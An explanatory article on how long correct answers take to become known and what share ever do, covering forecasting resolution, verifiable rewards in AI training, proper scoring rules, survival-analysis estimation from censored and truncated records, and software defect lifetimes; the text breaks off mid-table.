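# How Long Ground Truth Takes to Arrive, and How Much of It Ever Does

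## What do time to resolution and resolved fraction measure?

For a given kind of task, time to resolution is the time between someone's answer and the correct answer becoming known. Resolved fraction is the share of those tasks whose correct answer ever becomes known. Anyone who wants to grade answers or learn from them depends on both, whether the answers come from a weather forecaster, a medical researcher or an AI system.

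Time to resolution and resolved fraction vary widely across tasks, as four examples show. A programmer who runs a unit test, a short program that checks whether a piece of code gives the expected output for a given input, sees the result within seconds. If the same programmer declares the whole program free of serious defects, a user may hit a defect the next day or ten years later, and if no user ever does, the declaration is never finally proved. A forecaster who predicts whether an event will happen within the next ten years will have an answer by the end of that period. A published finding is already true or false when a reader judges it, but she may learn which only if someone repeats the study, and that may never happen.

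### The terms

Ground truth is the correct answer or actual outcome against which people judge an answer. A resolution is the event that settles the answer, either officially or by making it evident, such as a test finishing or an electoral commission publishing its count. Time to resolution, T, is the time from the answer to that event. For a defined set of tasks, F(t) is the share resolved within time t of being posed, and the graph of F(t) is the resolution curve. If people answer as soon as they get the task, F(t) is the probability that T is at most t. The curve never falls, and the level at which it finally flattens is the eventual resolved fraction, π.

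Machine learning research on data streams, where a model makes predictions one after another and learns the right labels afterwards, has older names for much of this. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) defines "verification latency" as the time between an input and its label, and counts the latency as infinite if the label never comes. It sorts streams into four regimes, based on whether labels are immediate or delayed and whether they come for all inputs or only some. Most of the work it surveyed on partly labelled streams assumed immediate labels, and little research had covered streams with both late and missing labels. Such streams are common enough in practice. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) lists fraud that a bank confirms only after a dispute,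 diagnoses that wait for laboratory results, and loans that default months after the lending decision.

### Waiting, checking and being right

The time spent waiting for an outcome is separate from the labour of checking it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions in the days around the start of October 2025, all due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December. The wait was two weeks to three months. An expert forecaster carefully resolved 100 of the questions by hand, with AI assistance, in an average of 13 minutes each. At that rate the full set would take about 325 hours. Adding questions increases the labour but not the wait, because all the questions are pending at the same time. AI agents could take over the checking in January, but they could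 not make the outcomes arrive sooner.

Some tasks take a lot of work but almost no waiting, such as checking every statement in a long history essay. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner makes a related point about AI models that reason step by step. She says that a question with a definite answer, such as one about chemical synthesis, is not always easy to verify.

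A question can also resolve immediately but incorrectly. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, had two small language models write programs for three collections of programming problems, ran the programs against each problem's public tests, and compared the results with the programs' actual correctness. Every program that failed a test was wrong. Of the programs that passed every public test, about 20% were still wrong in one collection, about 25% in another, and 64–67% in the third. Running the tests therefore correctly resolves within seconds whether a program passes them, but it resolves whether the program is correct that quickly only if a pass counts as a yes, and those answers are wrong at the rates above.

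Automatic checkers that compare a model's answer with an answer key also make errors. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports that the reliability of widely used checkers varies by 41 points, mainly because of how they treat spaces and line breaks and much less because of the mathematics.

In other fields, people assign a label by rule if the answer hasn't arrived after a fixed period. Researchers who train models to predict software defects often label a code change "clean" if no one has found a defect in it by then. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites earlier work that recommends waiting 90 days, as a compromise between labeling correctly and keeping up with change over time, although discovery took from one day to over 11 years, with project medians typically near or below 90 days. In a project whose median is exactly 90 days, half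 of the defective changes that anyone eventually catches would first enter the training data as clean.

### Where a question can end up

At any given date, a question that someone has answered is in one of six states:

- Settled correctly.
- Settled wrongly. In the hand-checked sample of 100, Bosse and colleagues found that their automatic system had given two wrong yes-or-no verdicts and had settled two questions that deserved no verdict. They put the overall error rate at 4.9%.
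- Annulled, meaning closed without an answer. The forecasting platform Metaculus divides this state in two: it marks a question "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "annulled" when the facts are clear but the question failed to provide for them. Forecasters receive no score in either case. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their own questions needed annulment, against a historical rate of about 8% at Metaculus.
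- Disputed, when people contest a verdict or cannot agree on one; who then has the authority to decide varies from one institution to another.
- Still open.
- Unable ever to settle.

Correct and incorrect resolutions both count towards F(t), because nobody can tell them apart at the time. Some errors are found later, and Metaculus then sometimes resolves the question again. Annulled questions do not count towards F(t), so a platform that writes careless questions has a lower π than one that asks about the same events more carefully.

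The last state needs care because "never settled" is easily confused with "impossible to settle". Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, separates three kinds of task. In a fully verifiable task, such as arithmetic, the input determines the correct output. In an ideally verifiable task, such as a medical diagnosis, the answer is determinate but some necessary information is missing, and more tests could supply it. In an unverifiable task, such as creative writing, correctness depends on tastes that have no fixed value, and more information does not help. A question can also be impossible to settle because the evidence is gone. *DataPraxis* (2026) describes a system for producing data-analysis tasks, in which a checking agent is instructed to call a claim unverifiable only if the data cannot settle it, not because someone skipped a feasible check.

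A published finding that nobody retests belongs with the skipped checks. It stays open until someone retests it, and meanwhile it lowers π just as an unanswerable question does. The resolved fraction therefore depends partly on the task and partly on how much effort people put into it. Money can raise the resolved fraction for neglected findings, but not for matters of taste.

### Verifiability in AI training

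The best-known list of what makes a task checkable comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, an essay of 2025. Its "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to solve it, and that the two rise in proportion. Wei breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
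2. Fast to verify: anyone can check a given solution in a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

Speed covers delay. Wei's example is a new diet, which takes a moment to propose but years to test on a general population. Scalability concerns labour, and low noise concerns the gap between resolution and truth. None of the conditions covers the share of answers that anyone ever verifies. Objective truth comes nearest, but people can agree on what would count as a true finding and still never run the study.

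Wei's omission is harmless for the tasks he has most in mind. If *any* solution takes a few seconds to check, then every solution can be checked and π is 1. The omission matters when a task falls short of that standard, because "not fast to verify" could mean that all its answers arrive after ten years, or that half arrive within seconds and the other half never. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, leaves out the same distinction in an alternative list quoted by Willison (2025). He asks that the environment be resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automated process can reward any specific attempt).

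Both lists grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a training program adjusts a model according to the numerical rewards its outputs receive. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that no one shows the model the right output at each step, so it learns only from the reward. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from a checker that returns 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for any other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this method under its usual name, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In one common version, the program samples a group of answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and makes the answers with a positive result more likely. The program can't use an answer that has no reward, so this kind of training needs a resolution,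 or some substitute for one, before the training run ends.

(Textbooks also speak of "delayed reward", but they mean something else: a reward at the end of a long chain of choices, which leaves it unclear which choice earned it. That difficulty arises even in a simulated game that lasts a second.)

### Probability forecasts and the Brier score

The best answer to an uncertain question is often a probability, but a single outcome cannot show that a probability of 70% was right or wrong. Forecasters therefore grade probabilities with a scoring rule. The oldest of these rules is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that forecasters could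 not game by misreporting their beliefs.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is 0.7. If she says 0.7, her Brier score will be 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, so her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 0.8, her expected score is 0.22, and if she says 1, it is 0.30. Lower scores are better, so she does best by saying what she believes. In general, if she says p and the true probability is q, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that misstating the probability by 0.1 therefore worsens the expected score by 0.01, whatever the true probability.

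A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a sensible-looking rule that is not proper, which awards as many points as the probability placed on what happened. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.7 probability expects 0.58 points for saying 0.7 and 0.70 points for saying 1, so she does best to exaggerate.

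Every one of these calculations contains the outcome, y, so there is no score without it. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) sets up the theory as a game in which, "in due course, Nature will reveal" the outcome. A low resolved fraction also makes good forecasters slower to identify, because each outcome carries little information. Suppose one forecaster always says 0.7 and another always says 0.6 for a series of independent events that each have a true probability of 0.7. The expected gap between their scores is 0.01 per question, and it takes about 340 resolved questions for the average gap to reach twice its standard error. If only 40% of questions ever resolve, that means asking about 840.

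### Why one number will not do

It is tempting to fold delay and resolved fraction into a single measure of how checkable a task is. A simple model shows what goes wrong. Let

F(t) = π(1 − e^(−λt)),

with t in years. A share π of the tasks will resolve sooner or later. Those that will do so resolve at a constant rate λ per year, so that e^(−λt) is the proportion of them still waiting at time t and 1/λ is their average wait. Task A has π = 0.9 and λ = 0.1. Task B has π = 0.4 and λ = 2.

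| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait, among those that resolve | 10 years | 6 months |
| Resolved after 1 year | 9% | 35% |
| Resolved after 5 years | 35% | 40% |
| Resolved after 10 years | 57% | 40% |
| Resolved eventually | 90% | 40% |

Someone who needs feedback within a year will prefer B, and someone assembling a historical record will prefer A. The curves cross shortly before the sixth year. No single average compares the tasks adequately. The average wait among resolved cases makes B look twenty times better, but it leaves out the 60% of B's cases that never resolve. The average over all cases is infinite for both tasks because each has some cases that never resolve. The median over all cases is about eight years for A, but B has no median because fewer than half of its cases ever resolve.

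Medical statisticians have used curves of this form, called cure models, since the 1940s for diseases in which some patients relapse and others never will. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, warn that if a study ends too early, patients who will never relapse can't be distinguished from those who have not relapsed yet. Similarly, cases that will never resolve can't be distinguished early on from those that have not resolved yet. In the first months F(t) is close to πλt, so it depends almost entirely on the product of π and λ. A task with π = 0.3 and λ = 0.3 has the same product as task A. After three months, about 2.2% of cases have resolved in each task, but 90% of task A's cases will eventually resolve, compared with 30% of the other task's.

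## How are delay and resolved fraction estimated from incomplete records?

When every task has had time to resolve, an analyst can draw the resolution curve by counting the share resolved after one year, after two, and so on. But most records are incomplete. Some tasks are still open when the analyst reads the record, some can no longer be tracked, and others were never recorded. Statisticians use survival analysis to handle the same gaps in records of patients and machine parts, and these methods also work for tasks if resolution takes the place of death. The survival function S(t), the share of patients alive after time t, becomes the share of tasks still open, so S(t) = 1 − F(t).

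### What goes missing

Suppose a platform has recorded its tasks since the start of 2020, and an analyst reads the record at the start of 2026. In the timeline below, "o" marks the day someone posed a task and "x" the day it resolved. The bars mark the start of the record and the day of the analysis.

```
        2016    2018    2020    2022    2024    2026    2028
Task A                  |   o-------x           |
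Task B                  |       o---------------|.......x
Task C  o.......x       |                       |
Task D  o---------------|-------x               |
```

Task A has a complete record, with a delay of two years. Task B will resolve in 2028, but in 2026 the analyst knows only that its delay is more than four years, so Task B is called right-censored. A task is also right-censored if the analyst loses track of it earlier, perhaps because a company stops publishing its bug reports.

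Tasks C and D began on the same day, but only D is in the record, because C resolved before record-keeping started in 2020. This is left truncation, and it makes delays look too long because old tasks that resolved quickly are missing. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024) describes a study which found that actors with an Academy Award lived almost four years longer than their less successful peers. A reanalysis found no significant difference after accounting for how long actors had to live to win. The first estimates of COVID-19's incubation time had a similar flaw. They used travellers who fell ill after leaving Wuhan, so they missed many people who fell ill quickly. According to *Two biases in incubation time estimation related to exposure* (2024), ignoring this bias makes both the median and the 95th percentile several days too high.

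If the platform lists only tasks that have resolved, task B is missing from the data. This is right truncation, and it makes delays look too short. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) illustrates right censoring and right truncation with the same diagram, but with the arrows reversed. A long delay is censored if cases enter the data at their first event, and absent if they enter at their second. Registering tasks on the day they are posed therefore leads to censoring, which is the easier problem.

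Right truncation can make delays look much shorter than they are. For 65 early COVID-19 cases, *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* gives a mean incubation time of 3.49 days without a correction and 4.69 days with one. The correction also raises the quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 days to 14. The bias is worst when the number of cases is growing fast, because most infections are then recent, and only the recent ones with short incubation times have produced symptoms. The same would happen on a growing forecasting platform. If the number of new questions doubles every year, and questions resolve at a constant rate with a true average wait of two years, the average wait among those already resolved is about ten months.

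### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

The standard remedy for right censoring comes from Kaplan and Meier's *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958), though they found that Böhmer had proposed it in 1912. The method splits the wait into short intervals. With yearly intervals, S(3), the probability that a task is still open after three years, is the product of three probabilities, each the chance that a task stays open through one year given that it was open at the start of that year. Estimating each one requires only the tasks under observation during that year.

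If n tasks are open and under observation at the start of a stretch and d of them resolve during it, the natural estimate of the probability of staying open is (n − d)/n. It is also the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed count most probable. Multiplying over all stretches up to time t gives

S(t) = ∏ (1 − d/n).

In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks posed at the same time, 20 resolve in the first year, and another 10 then leave observation. The table shows what happens to the remaining 70.

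| Year | Open at start | Resolve | Leave | Stay open through the year | Still open since the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 80/100 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 70 | 14 | 16 | 56/70 = 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 0 | 36/40 = 0.9 | 0.576 |

The estimated share resolved within three years is 1 − 0.576, or 42.4%. A naive count gives 38 out of 100, or 38%, because it treats the 26 tasks that left as never resolving. Dropping those 26 is no better, since it gives 38 out of 74, or 51%. In an example from Kaplan and Meier, dropping the losses cuts the estimated share of survivors from 12.7% to 1.8%, which they call "an absurd result".

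The extra 4.4 tasks are estimated resolutions among the tasks that left. For the ten that left after year 1, the estimator applies the 28% rate at which observed tasks resolved over the next two years, which adds 2.8 tasks. For the 16 that left after year 2, it applies the 10% rate for year 3, which adds 1.6. The standard error of the 42.4% estimate is about 5.4 points, so with only 100 tasks, chance matters as much as the correction. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error would be about half a point, but the naive count would still be 4.4 points too low.

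The table also assumes that within each year the resolutions come before the departures. If the departures came first, the estimate would be 48.1%. Exact dates remove the ambiguity because the analyst can then recalculate at each resolution.

Alligon and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases, about 31% of them censored, with a true median delay of 25. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the median was 25.09, while the estimate from uncensored cases alone was 22.06. Left truncation requires only a small change to the method, which is to count a task among the n only from the moment it comes under observation. Task D, for instance, joins the calculation at the start of its fifth year of waiting and contributes nothing to the estimates for the first four years.

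These estimates assume that tasks leave observation for reasons unrelated to how soon they would resolve. The simulation was built to satisfy this assumption. The assumption fails badly where the delay depends on the answer itself, as when bad news arrives sooner than good. Kaplan and Meier warn that in practice it "deserves careful scrutiny", and point out that the times of death and loss alone can never refute it, because some model with independent losses always fits them. They suggest grouping the records by another variable related to the cause of loss, such as the starting date, and estimating each group separately. Without assuming anything about the 26 missing tasks, an analyst can still bound the share resolved within three years. It is 38% if none of them resolved in that time and 64% if all of them did.

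### Lists that hold only resolved tasks

Right truncation needs a different calculation. Suppose an analyst at the end of 2025 reads a list of the resolved tasks from three yearly batches, each posed at the start of its year.

| Posed in | Resolved in 1st year | In 2nd year | In 3rd year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 2024 | 50 | 30 | – |
| 2025 | 50 | – | – |

Of the 230 tasks on the list, 150 (65%) resolved in their first year. That share is too high because the later batches have not had time to contribute slow cases. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, describe how to correct this bias by running the Kaplan–Meier calculation backwards from the longest delay. Only the 2023 batch had three years, and 80 of its 100 listed tasks (80%) took two years or less. The 2023 and 2024 batches both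 had at least two years, and 100 of their 160 tasks that took two years or less (62.5%) took one year or less. Among tasks that resolve within three years, the estimated share that resolves in the first year is therefore 0.8 × 0.625 = 50%.

The resolved fraction can't be estimated from such a list. The 2023 row would look the same if people had posed 100 tasks that year and all had resolved, or if they had posed 10,000 and 9,900 would never resolve. Seaman and colleagues show that the share of cases that finish within the observed window cancels out of the formula for the probability of the data, so the data are consistent with any share between 0 and 1. Fitting a smooth curve to the delays gives an estimate of that share, but only by extending the curve past the data, and even a perfect fit inside the window is no evidence for the estimate.

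### Answers and annulments

So far a task has counted as resolved however it closed, even if it was annulled. Statisticians would call annulment a competing risk, because it makes an answer impossible. This is different from censoring, where an answer may still arrive but the researchers won't observe it.

Suppose that 4, 4 and 2 of the resolutions in the three years were in fact annulments. That leaves 16, 10 and 2 answers. To find the share answered by year 3, called the cumulative incidence, the analyst takes each year's chance of an answer and multiplies it by the share of tasks still open, in any sense, when the year begins:

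- Answered: 1 × 16/100 + 0.8 × 10/70 + 0.64 × 2/40 = 30.6%
- Annulled: 1 × 4/100 + 0.8 × 4/70 + 0.64 × 2/40 = 11.8%

The two add up to the 42.4% that closed. Since annulments do not count towards F(t), F(3) is 30.6%.

*Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (2016) gives the general rule that one minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate overstates how often an outcome occurs when other outcomes compete with it. A common mistake is to treat the annulled questions as censored and apply Kaplan–Meier to the answers. This gives an answered share of 1 − 0.84 × 0.857 × 0.95 = 31.6%, which is too high because it assumes that some of the annulled questions will be answered later. Treating the answered questions as censored instead gives an annulled share of 14.0%. The two shares add up to 45.6%, which is more than the share of questions that have closed.

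The error is small here because annulments are few. It is larger in the data Alligon and colleagues cite on bone marrow and stem cell transplants, where many patients die without a relapse. Treating those deaths as censored gave a five-year relapse probability of about 52%, compared with about 32% when deaths were handled correctly.

The 31.6% estimates the share of questions that would have been answered if none had needed to be annulled, which might interest a platform that plans to write its questions more carefully. But this estimate assumes that the annulled questions were otherwise like the rest, and *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* notes that such independence is untestable. Vague questions, for example, might well have been slow to settle even if they hadn't been annulled. The cumulative incidence doesn't need this assumption because it describes what happened.

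### Tasks that never resolve

The Kaplan–Meier curve stops where the observations stop. To go from F(3) to the eventual resolved fraction π takes a model of what comes later. The usual choice is a cure model, like the one behind the earlier comparison of tasks A and B. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, trace its general form, the mixture cure model, to papers by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952:

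S(t) = (1 − π) + πS₀(t).

Here S₀(t) is the share still open at time t among the tasks that will resolve. It eventually falls to zero, so S(t) levels off at 1 − π. The earlier constant-rate curve is the case S₀(t) = e^(−λt).

The first months of a record cannot settle π, and three years may not be enough either, as these two curves show.

| | π = 1, λ = 0.10 | π = 0.5, λ = 0.2435 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved after 1 year | 9.5% | 10.8% |
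| After 2 years | 18.1% | 19.3% |
| After 3 years | 26% | 26% |
| After 10 years | 63% | 46% |
| Eventually | 100% | 50% |

The two curves never differ by much more than a percentage point in the first three years. Even an analyst who had the exact date of every resolution and knew that resolutions come at a constant rate would need about 1,000 tasks for the difference in shape to reach twice its standard error.

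Usually nobody knows the form of the delays, and then no number of tasks is enough to determine π, the fraction that will ever resolve. Suppose a record ends after three years with 26% of tasks resolved, and F(t) is the fraction resolved by time t. A model can use any π from 26% to 100% and still fit the record perfectly if it assumes that F(t)/π of the tasks that will ever resolve have done so by time t. The model's overall resolved fraction is then π × F(t)/π, which equals F(t). The choices of π differ only in what happens after the record ends.

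This is why Mudunkotuwa and colleagues separate two senses in which a cure model can be identifiable, meaning that only one set of values fits. The common versions of the model have a unique π if the whole survival curve is known, out to infinity, but when the record stops, π is unique only if the record is long enough.

### How long is long enough?

In the 1990s Maller and Zhou worked out the condition for sufficient follow-up that statisticians still use. The longest time for which anyone could observe a task must be at least as long as the longest delay of any task that resolves. Xie, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom (2023), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes*, state that the final height of the Kaplan–Meier estimate of F(t) approaches π as the sample grows if and only if follow-up is sufficient. With shorter follow-up, the estimate of π is too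 low.

The condition almost never holds if taken literally, because delays that end at a constant rate have no maximum, and cancers occasionally return after 20 years. Yuen and Musta (2024) therefore propose a practical version in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, which treats follow-up as long enough when no more than a small share of the eventual resolvers, say 1%, are still waiting at the end. With a 1% limit, the shortfall in π is at most one percentage point. Reaching that limit takes 19 years for the curve with λ = 0.2435 and 46 years for the curve with λ = 0.10.

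Most analysts look for a plateau, a long flat stretch at the end of the curve. Maller and Zhou's test measures the time between the last event and the end of the record, then counts the events in a window of the same length just before the last event. If that window holds many events, the flat stretch is unlikely to be due to chance. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues apply a later version to 261 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, where the event was death, relapse or the failure of the initial treatment. The last event came after 4.6 years, and the longest follow-up was 7.3 years. The preceding window held 19 events, above the test's threshold of 9.41, so they judged the follow-up sufficient. The curve had levelled off with 33% of patients free of any event. When they cut off the same data at one year, the curve was still falling.

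They also apply RECeUS, a procedure by Selukar and Othus that accepts a fitted cure model if the estimated share that never has the event is above 2.5% and the ratio S₀(t)/S(t) at the end of follow-up is below 0.05. The leukaemia data meet both conditions, with values of 32% and 0.006. The curve with π = 0.5 in the table above would fail, because its ratio after three years is 0.65.

These tests have known weaknesses. In simulations by Xie and colleagues, the plateau test declared follow-up sufficient more often than its stated error rate allows. Their own test reverses the burden of proof: it presumes that follow-up is sufficient and looks for evidence that it is not. It compares the final height of the curve with an extrapolation from three equally spaced points, a, b and c:

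a + (b − a)²/(2b − a − c).

In the example of 100 tasks, the resolved shares after one, two and three years are 20%, 36% and 42.4%, from which the formula extrapolates an eventual share π of 47%. A year earlier, the points would have been 0%, 20% and 36%, and the formula would have given 100%, so one more year of data cut the estimate by more than half.

A test that presumes follow-up is sufficient can also fail to detect that it isn't. In the least favourable setting that Xie and colleagues simulated, their test detected insufficient follow-up in 13% of samples of 400 and 94% of samples of 1,800. Yuen and Musta conclude that an analyst in doubt should presume follow-up is insufficient and require strong evidence to decide otherwise, because wrongly trusting a plateau does more harm than wrongly distrusting one. That seems right for most task records, where there is no equivalent of the medical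 knowledge that might justify trusting a plateau.

Silva-Resende and colleagues calculate how many more years of observation are needed by extending a fitted model until its curve comes within a chosen distance of its plateau. But several models fit a short record about equally well, so an analyst with the three-year record above might calculate that she needs 16 more years or 43, depending on which model she used. The calculation is more useful for a record that is already nearly long enough.

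They also review rules for when to call a patient cured. One rule does so once a patient who is still alive has a 95% chance of belonging to the cured group. People could use the same rule to decide when to stop waiting on an open task. The 95% point comes after about 12 years if π = 0.5 and λ = 0.2435, and never comes if π = 1.

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a comparison of six cancer trials, each analysed at two dates, in which early cure-model estimates of mean survival could differ meaningfully from later ones, in no predictable direction. They also found that the way data are collected can affect whether they support a cure model. In a transplant study of 48 patients, doctors followed patients actively for one year and passively afterwards. The data up to one year supported a cure model, but the full data gave little support for one. For tasks, the danger is that people lose interest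 and stop checking, which makes the curve go flat even if the remaining tasks could still have produced outcomes.

A pooled record can also hide insufficient follow-up if it mixes quick tasks with slow ones. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom, 2025) extends the practical test to separate categories. Requiring every category to pass its own test proved too conservative, so adequate records often failed.

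### Which summary to report

The safest summaries cover only delays up to the longest follow-up, because there are no data beyond it. *Proximal Survival Analysis for Dependent Left Truncation* (2025) takes the view that any reasonable target of estimation should be limited to that range. Kaplan and Meier give the example of a sample in which half die in one day and the other half are alive after 1,000 days. They say one should report that 50% survive 1,000 days, not that 50% survive forever.

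The median delay is easy to understand, but it exists only if at least half of all tasks eventually resolve. In the example of 100 tasks, fewer than half have resolved after three years, so the median is over three years, if it exists. The median among resolved tasks always exists, but it is misleading in the same way as their average.

Estimating F(t), the share resolved by a stated date, requires no assumption about what happens later. People want to know figures like this, such as the share of drug approvals confirmed within five years, but F(t) at five years doesn't show when in that period the confirmations came.

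The restricted mean delay accounts for timing by averaging min(T, L), where T is the time a task takes to resolve and L is a horizon the analyst chooses. With a three-year horizon, a task that resolves after two years counts as two, and a task still open at three years counts as three. Kaplan and Meier credit the idea to the statistician Irwin. In *Restricted mean survival time*, Royston and Parmar (2013) recommend the measure for clinical trials and describe it as the area under the survival curve up to the chosen time. In the example, if tasks close evenly through each year, that area is 0.90 + 0.72 + 0.61, so the average task spends 2.23 of its first three years open.

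Tasks A and B from the earlier comparison show how much the choice matters. Task A has a resolved fraction of π = 0.9 and an average wait of ten years among cases that resolve, while task B has π = 0.4 and an average wait of six months.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay | 8 years | none |
| Resolved within 10 years | 57% | 40% |
| Resolved within 20 years | 78% | 40% |
| Restricted mean, 10-year horizon | 6.7 years | 6.2 years |
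| Restricted mean, 20-year horizon | 9.8 years | 12.2 years |

By the restricted mean, B is the quicker task over ten years but the slower one over twenty, so the figure means little without its horizon. Kaplan and Meier also advise reporting the share of tasks still open at the horizon. For B over ten years, the restricted mean is 6.2 years and 60% of tasks are still open. Those open tasks account for 6.0 of the 6.2 years.

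## How long do software defects stay hidden?

Software is one of the easier fields in which to measure delay, because version control systems such as git store each change to a program as a dated "commit". A defect's lifetime runs from the commit that introduced it to the commit that fixed it. Whoever accepted the first of these commits in effect judged the code sound, and was shown to be wrong when the defect was discovered. Lifetimes slightly overstate how long defects stay hidden, because developers need time to fix a defect after finding it.

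### Dating the mistake

The fix for a defect is easy to date, but the original mistake is harder to date because it may be years old and other people may have rearranged the code since. In *A twenty-five years old curl bug*, Stenberg (2024) describes tracing by hand every confirmed security flaw in curl, the file-transfer program he leads. Across 161 flaws, the median lifetime was 2,583 days (about 7 years) and the longest was 9,039 days (about 25 years). In *More views on curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2025) points out that the project therefore can't measure how a change in its coding habits affects security until many years later.

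*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimates when thousands of vulnerabilities, which are defects that an attacker could exploit, entered the code. For each fix, a program uses git to find the commits that last changed the lines the fix removed and the lines next to those it added. It then averages the dates of those commits, giving more weight to commits that turn up more often. If three lines lead back to January 2012 and one to January 2016, the estimate is January 2013.

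They checked the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), the Chromium browser and the Apache web server. Other people had already identified the commits that introduced these vulnerabilities. The true mean lifetime was 1,248 days. The estimates were 117 days too long on average, with a standard deviation of 933 days, so an estimate for a single vulnerability is very unreliable. In a group of 100, the random errors mostly cancel, leaving a margin of about 176 days either way. Averaging doesn't remove consistent errors, such as the kernel estimates being 163 days too long. An older method, which takes the most recent commit it finds, gave lifetimes 347 days too short.

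### Vulnerabilities in eleven projects

The full study covers 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects and gives lifetimes for 5,436 of them. All have an entry in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).

| Project | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (browser) | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Firefox (browser) | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
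| OpenSSL (encryption) | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| tcpdump (network monitoring) | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |
| All 11 projects | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |

Lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, the same constant-rate curve as in the comparison of tasks A and B. With a mean of 4.1 years, about 22% of the vulnerabilities yet to be found are found each year, however old they are. The curve fits well up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of the cases. But it describes only vulnerabilities that people found, so it can't be used to estimate π, the share that are ever found.

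The average lifetime of the flaws fixed each year also rose, by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that new flaws keep arriving while the code as a whole gets older. They think it unlikely that developers now introduce fewer flaws, leaving mostly old ones to find, because that would have changed the shape of the distribution, which stayed exponential. Some of the rise would have happened anyway, since a five-year-old project can't yet have a ten-year-old flaw.

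### Ordinary bugs in the Linux kernel

Linux kernel developers who fix a bug are supposed to add a "Fixes" tag that names the commit that introduced it. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected 125,183 pairs of introducing and fixing commits. The mean time between the two was 2.1 years and the median was 0.7. About 13.5% of the bugs lasted more than five years, and the longest lasted 20.7.

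Qu calls these records vulnerabilities, but only 158 mention a CVE number, and most are ordinary bugs. That probably explains much of the gap between 2.1 years and the 4.7 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for kernel vulnerabilities. *Security bug lifetime* (Kees Cook, 2016) reported about five years for 557 kernel vulnerabilities. Many ordinary bugs never reach users. In version 6.0 of the kernel, 672 of the 2,784 tags pointed to mistakes that developers had made earlier in the same development cycle (Corbet, 2022, *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history*).

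The tag also leaves out most fixes, since only 28% of the roughly 448,000 commits that mention some kind of fix carry it. Qu suspects that the tagged bugs are the more serious ones. Very old bugs may be missing too, because a developer who can't trace a bug to its origin can't tag it.

### How the record distorts the averages

Qu first looked only at fixes from 2025, which gave a mean lifetime of 2.8 years, and attributed the higher figure to a backlog of very old bugs. The backlog explains part of the difference, but the full history is itself biased toward short lifetimes because the kernel's git record starts in April 2005. A bug fixed in 2010, for example, can't have a recorded lifetime of more than about five years. If developers had introduced bugs at a steady pace since 2005, tagged every fix, and found bugs at a constant rate, after four years on average, the mean would be 3.9 years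 for the 2025 fixes and about 3 for the full history. Under those assumptions, the 2025 fixes give the better estimate.

The biases are stronger when Qu sorts the bugs by the year of the mistake.

| Introduced in | Found within a year | Mean lifetime in years | Recorded bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0% | 9.9 | 1,033 |
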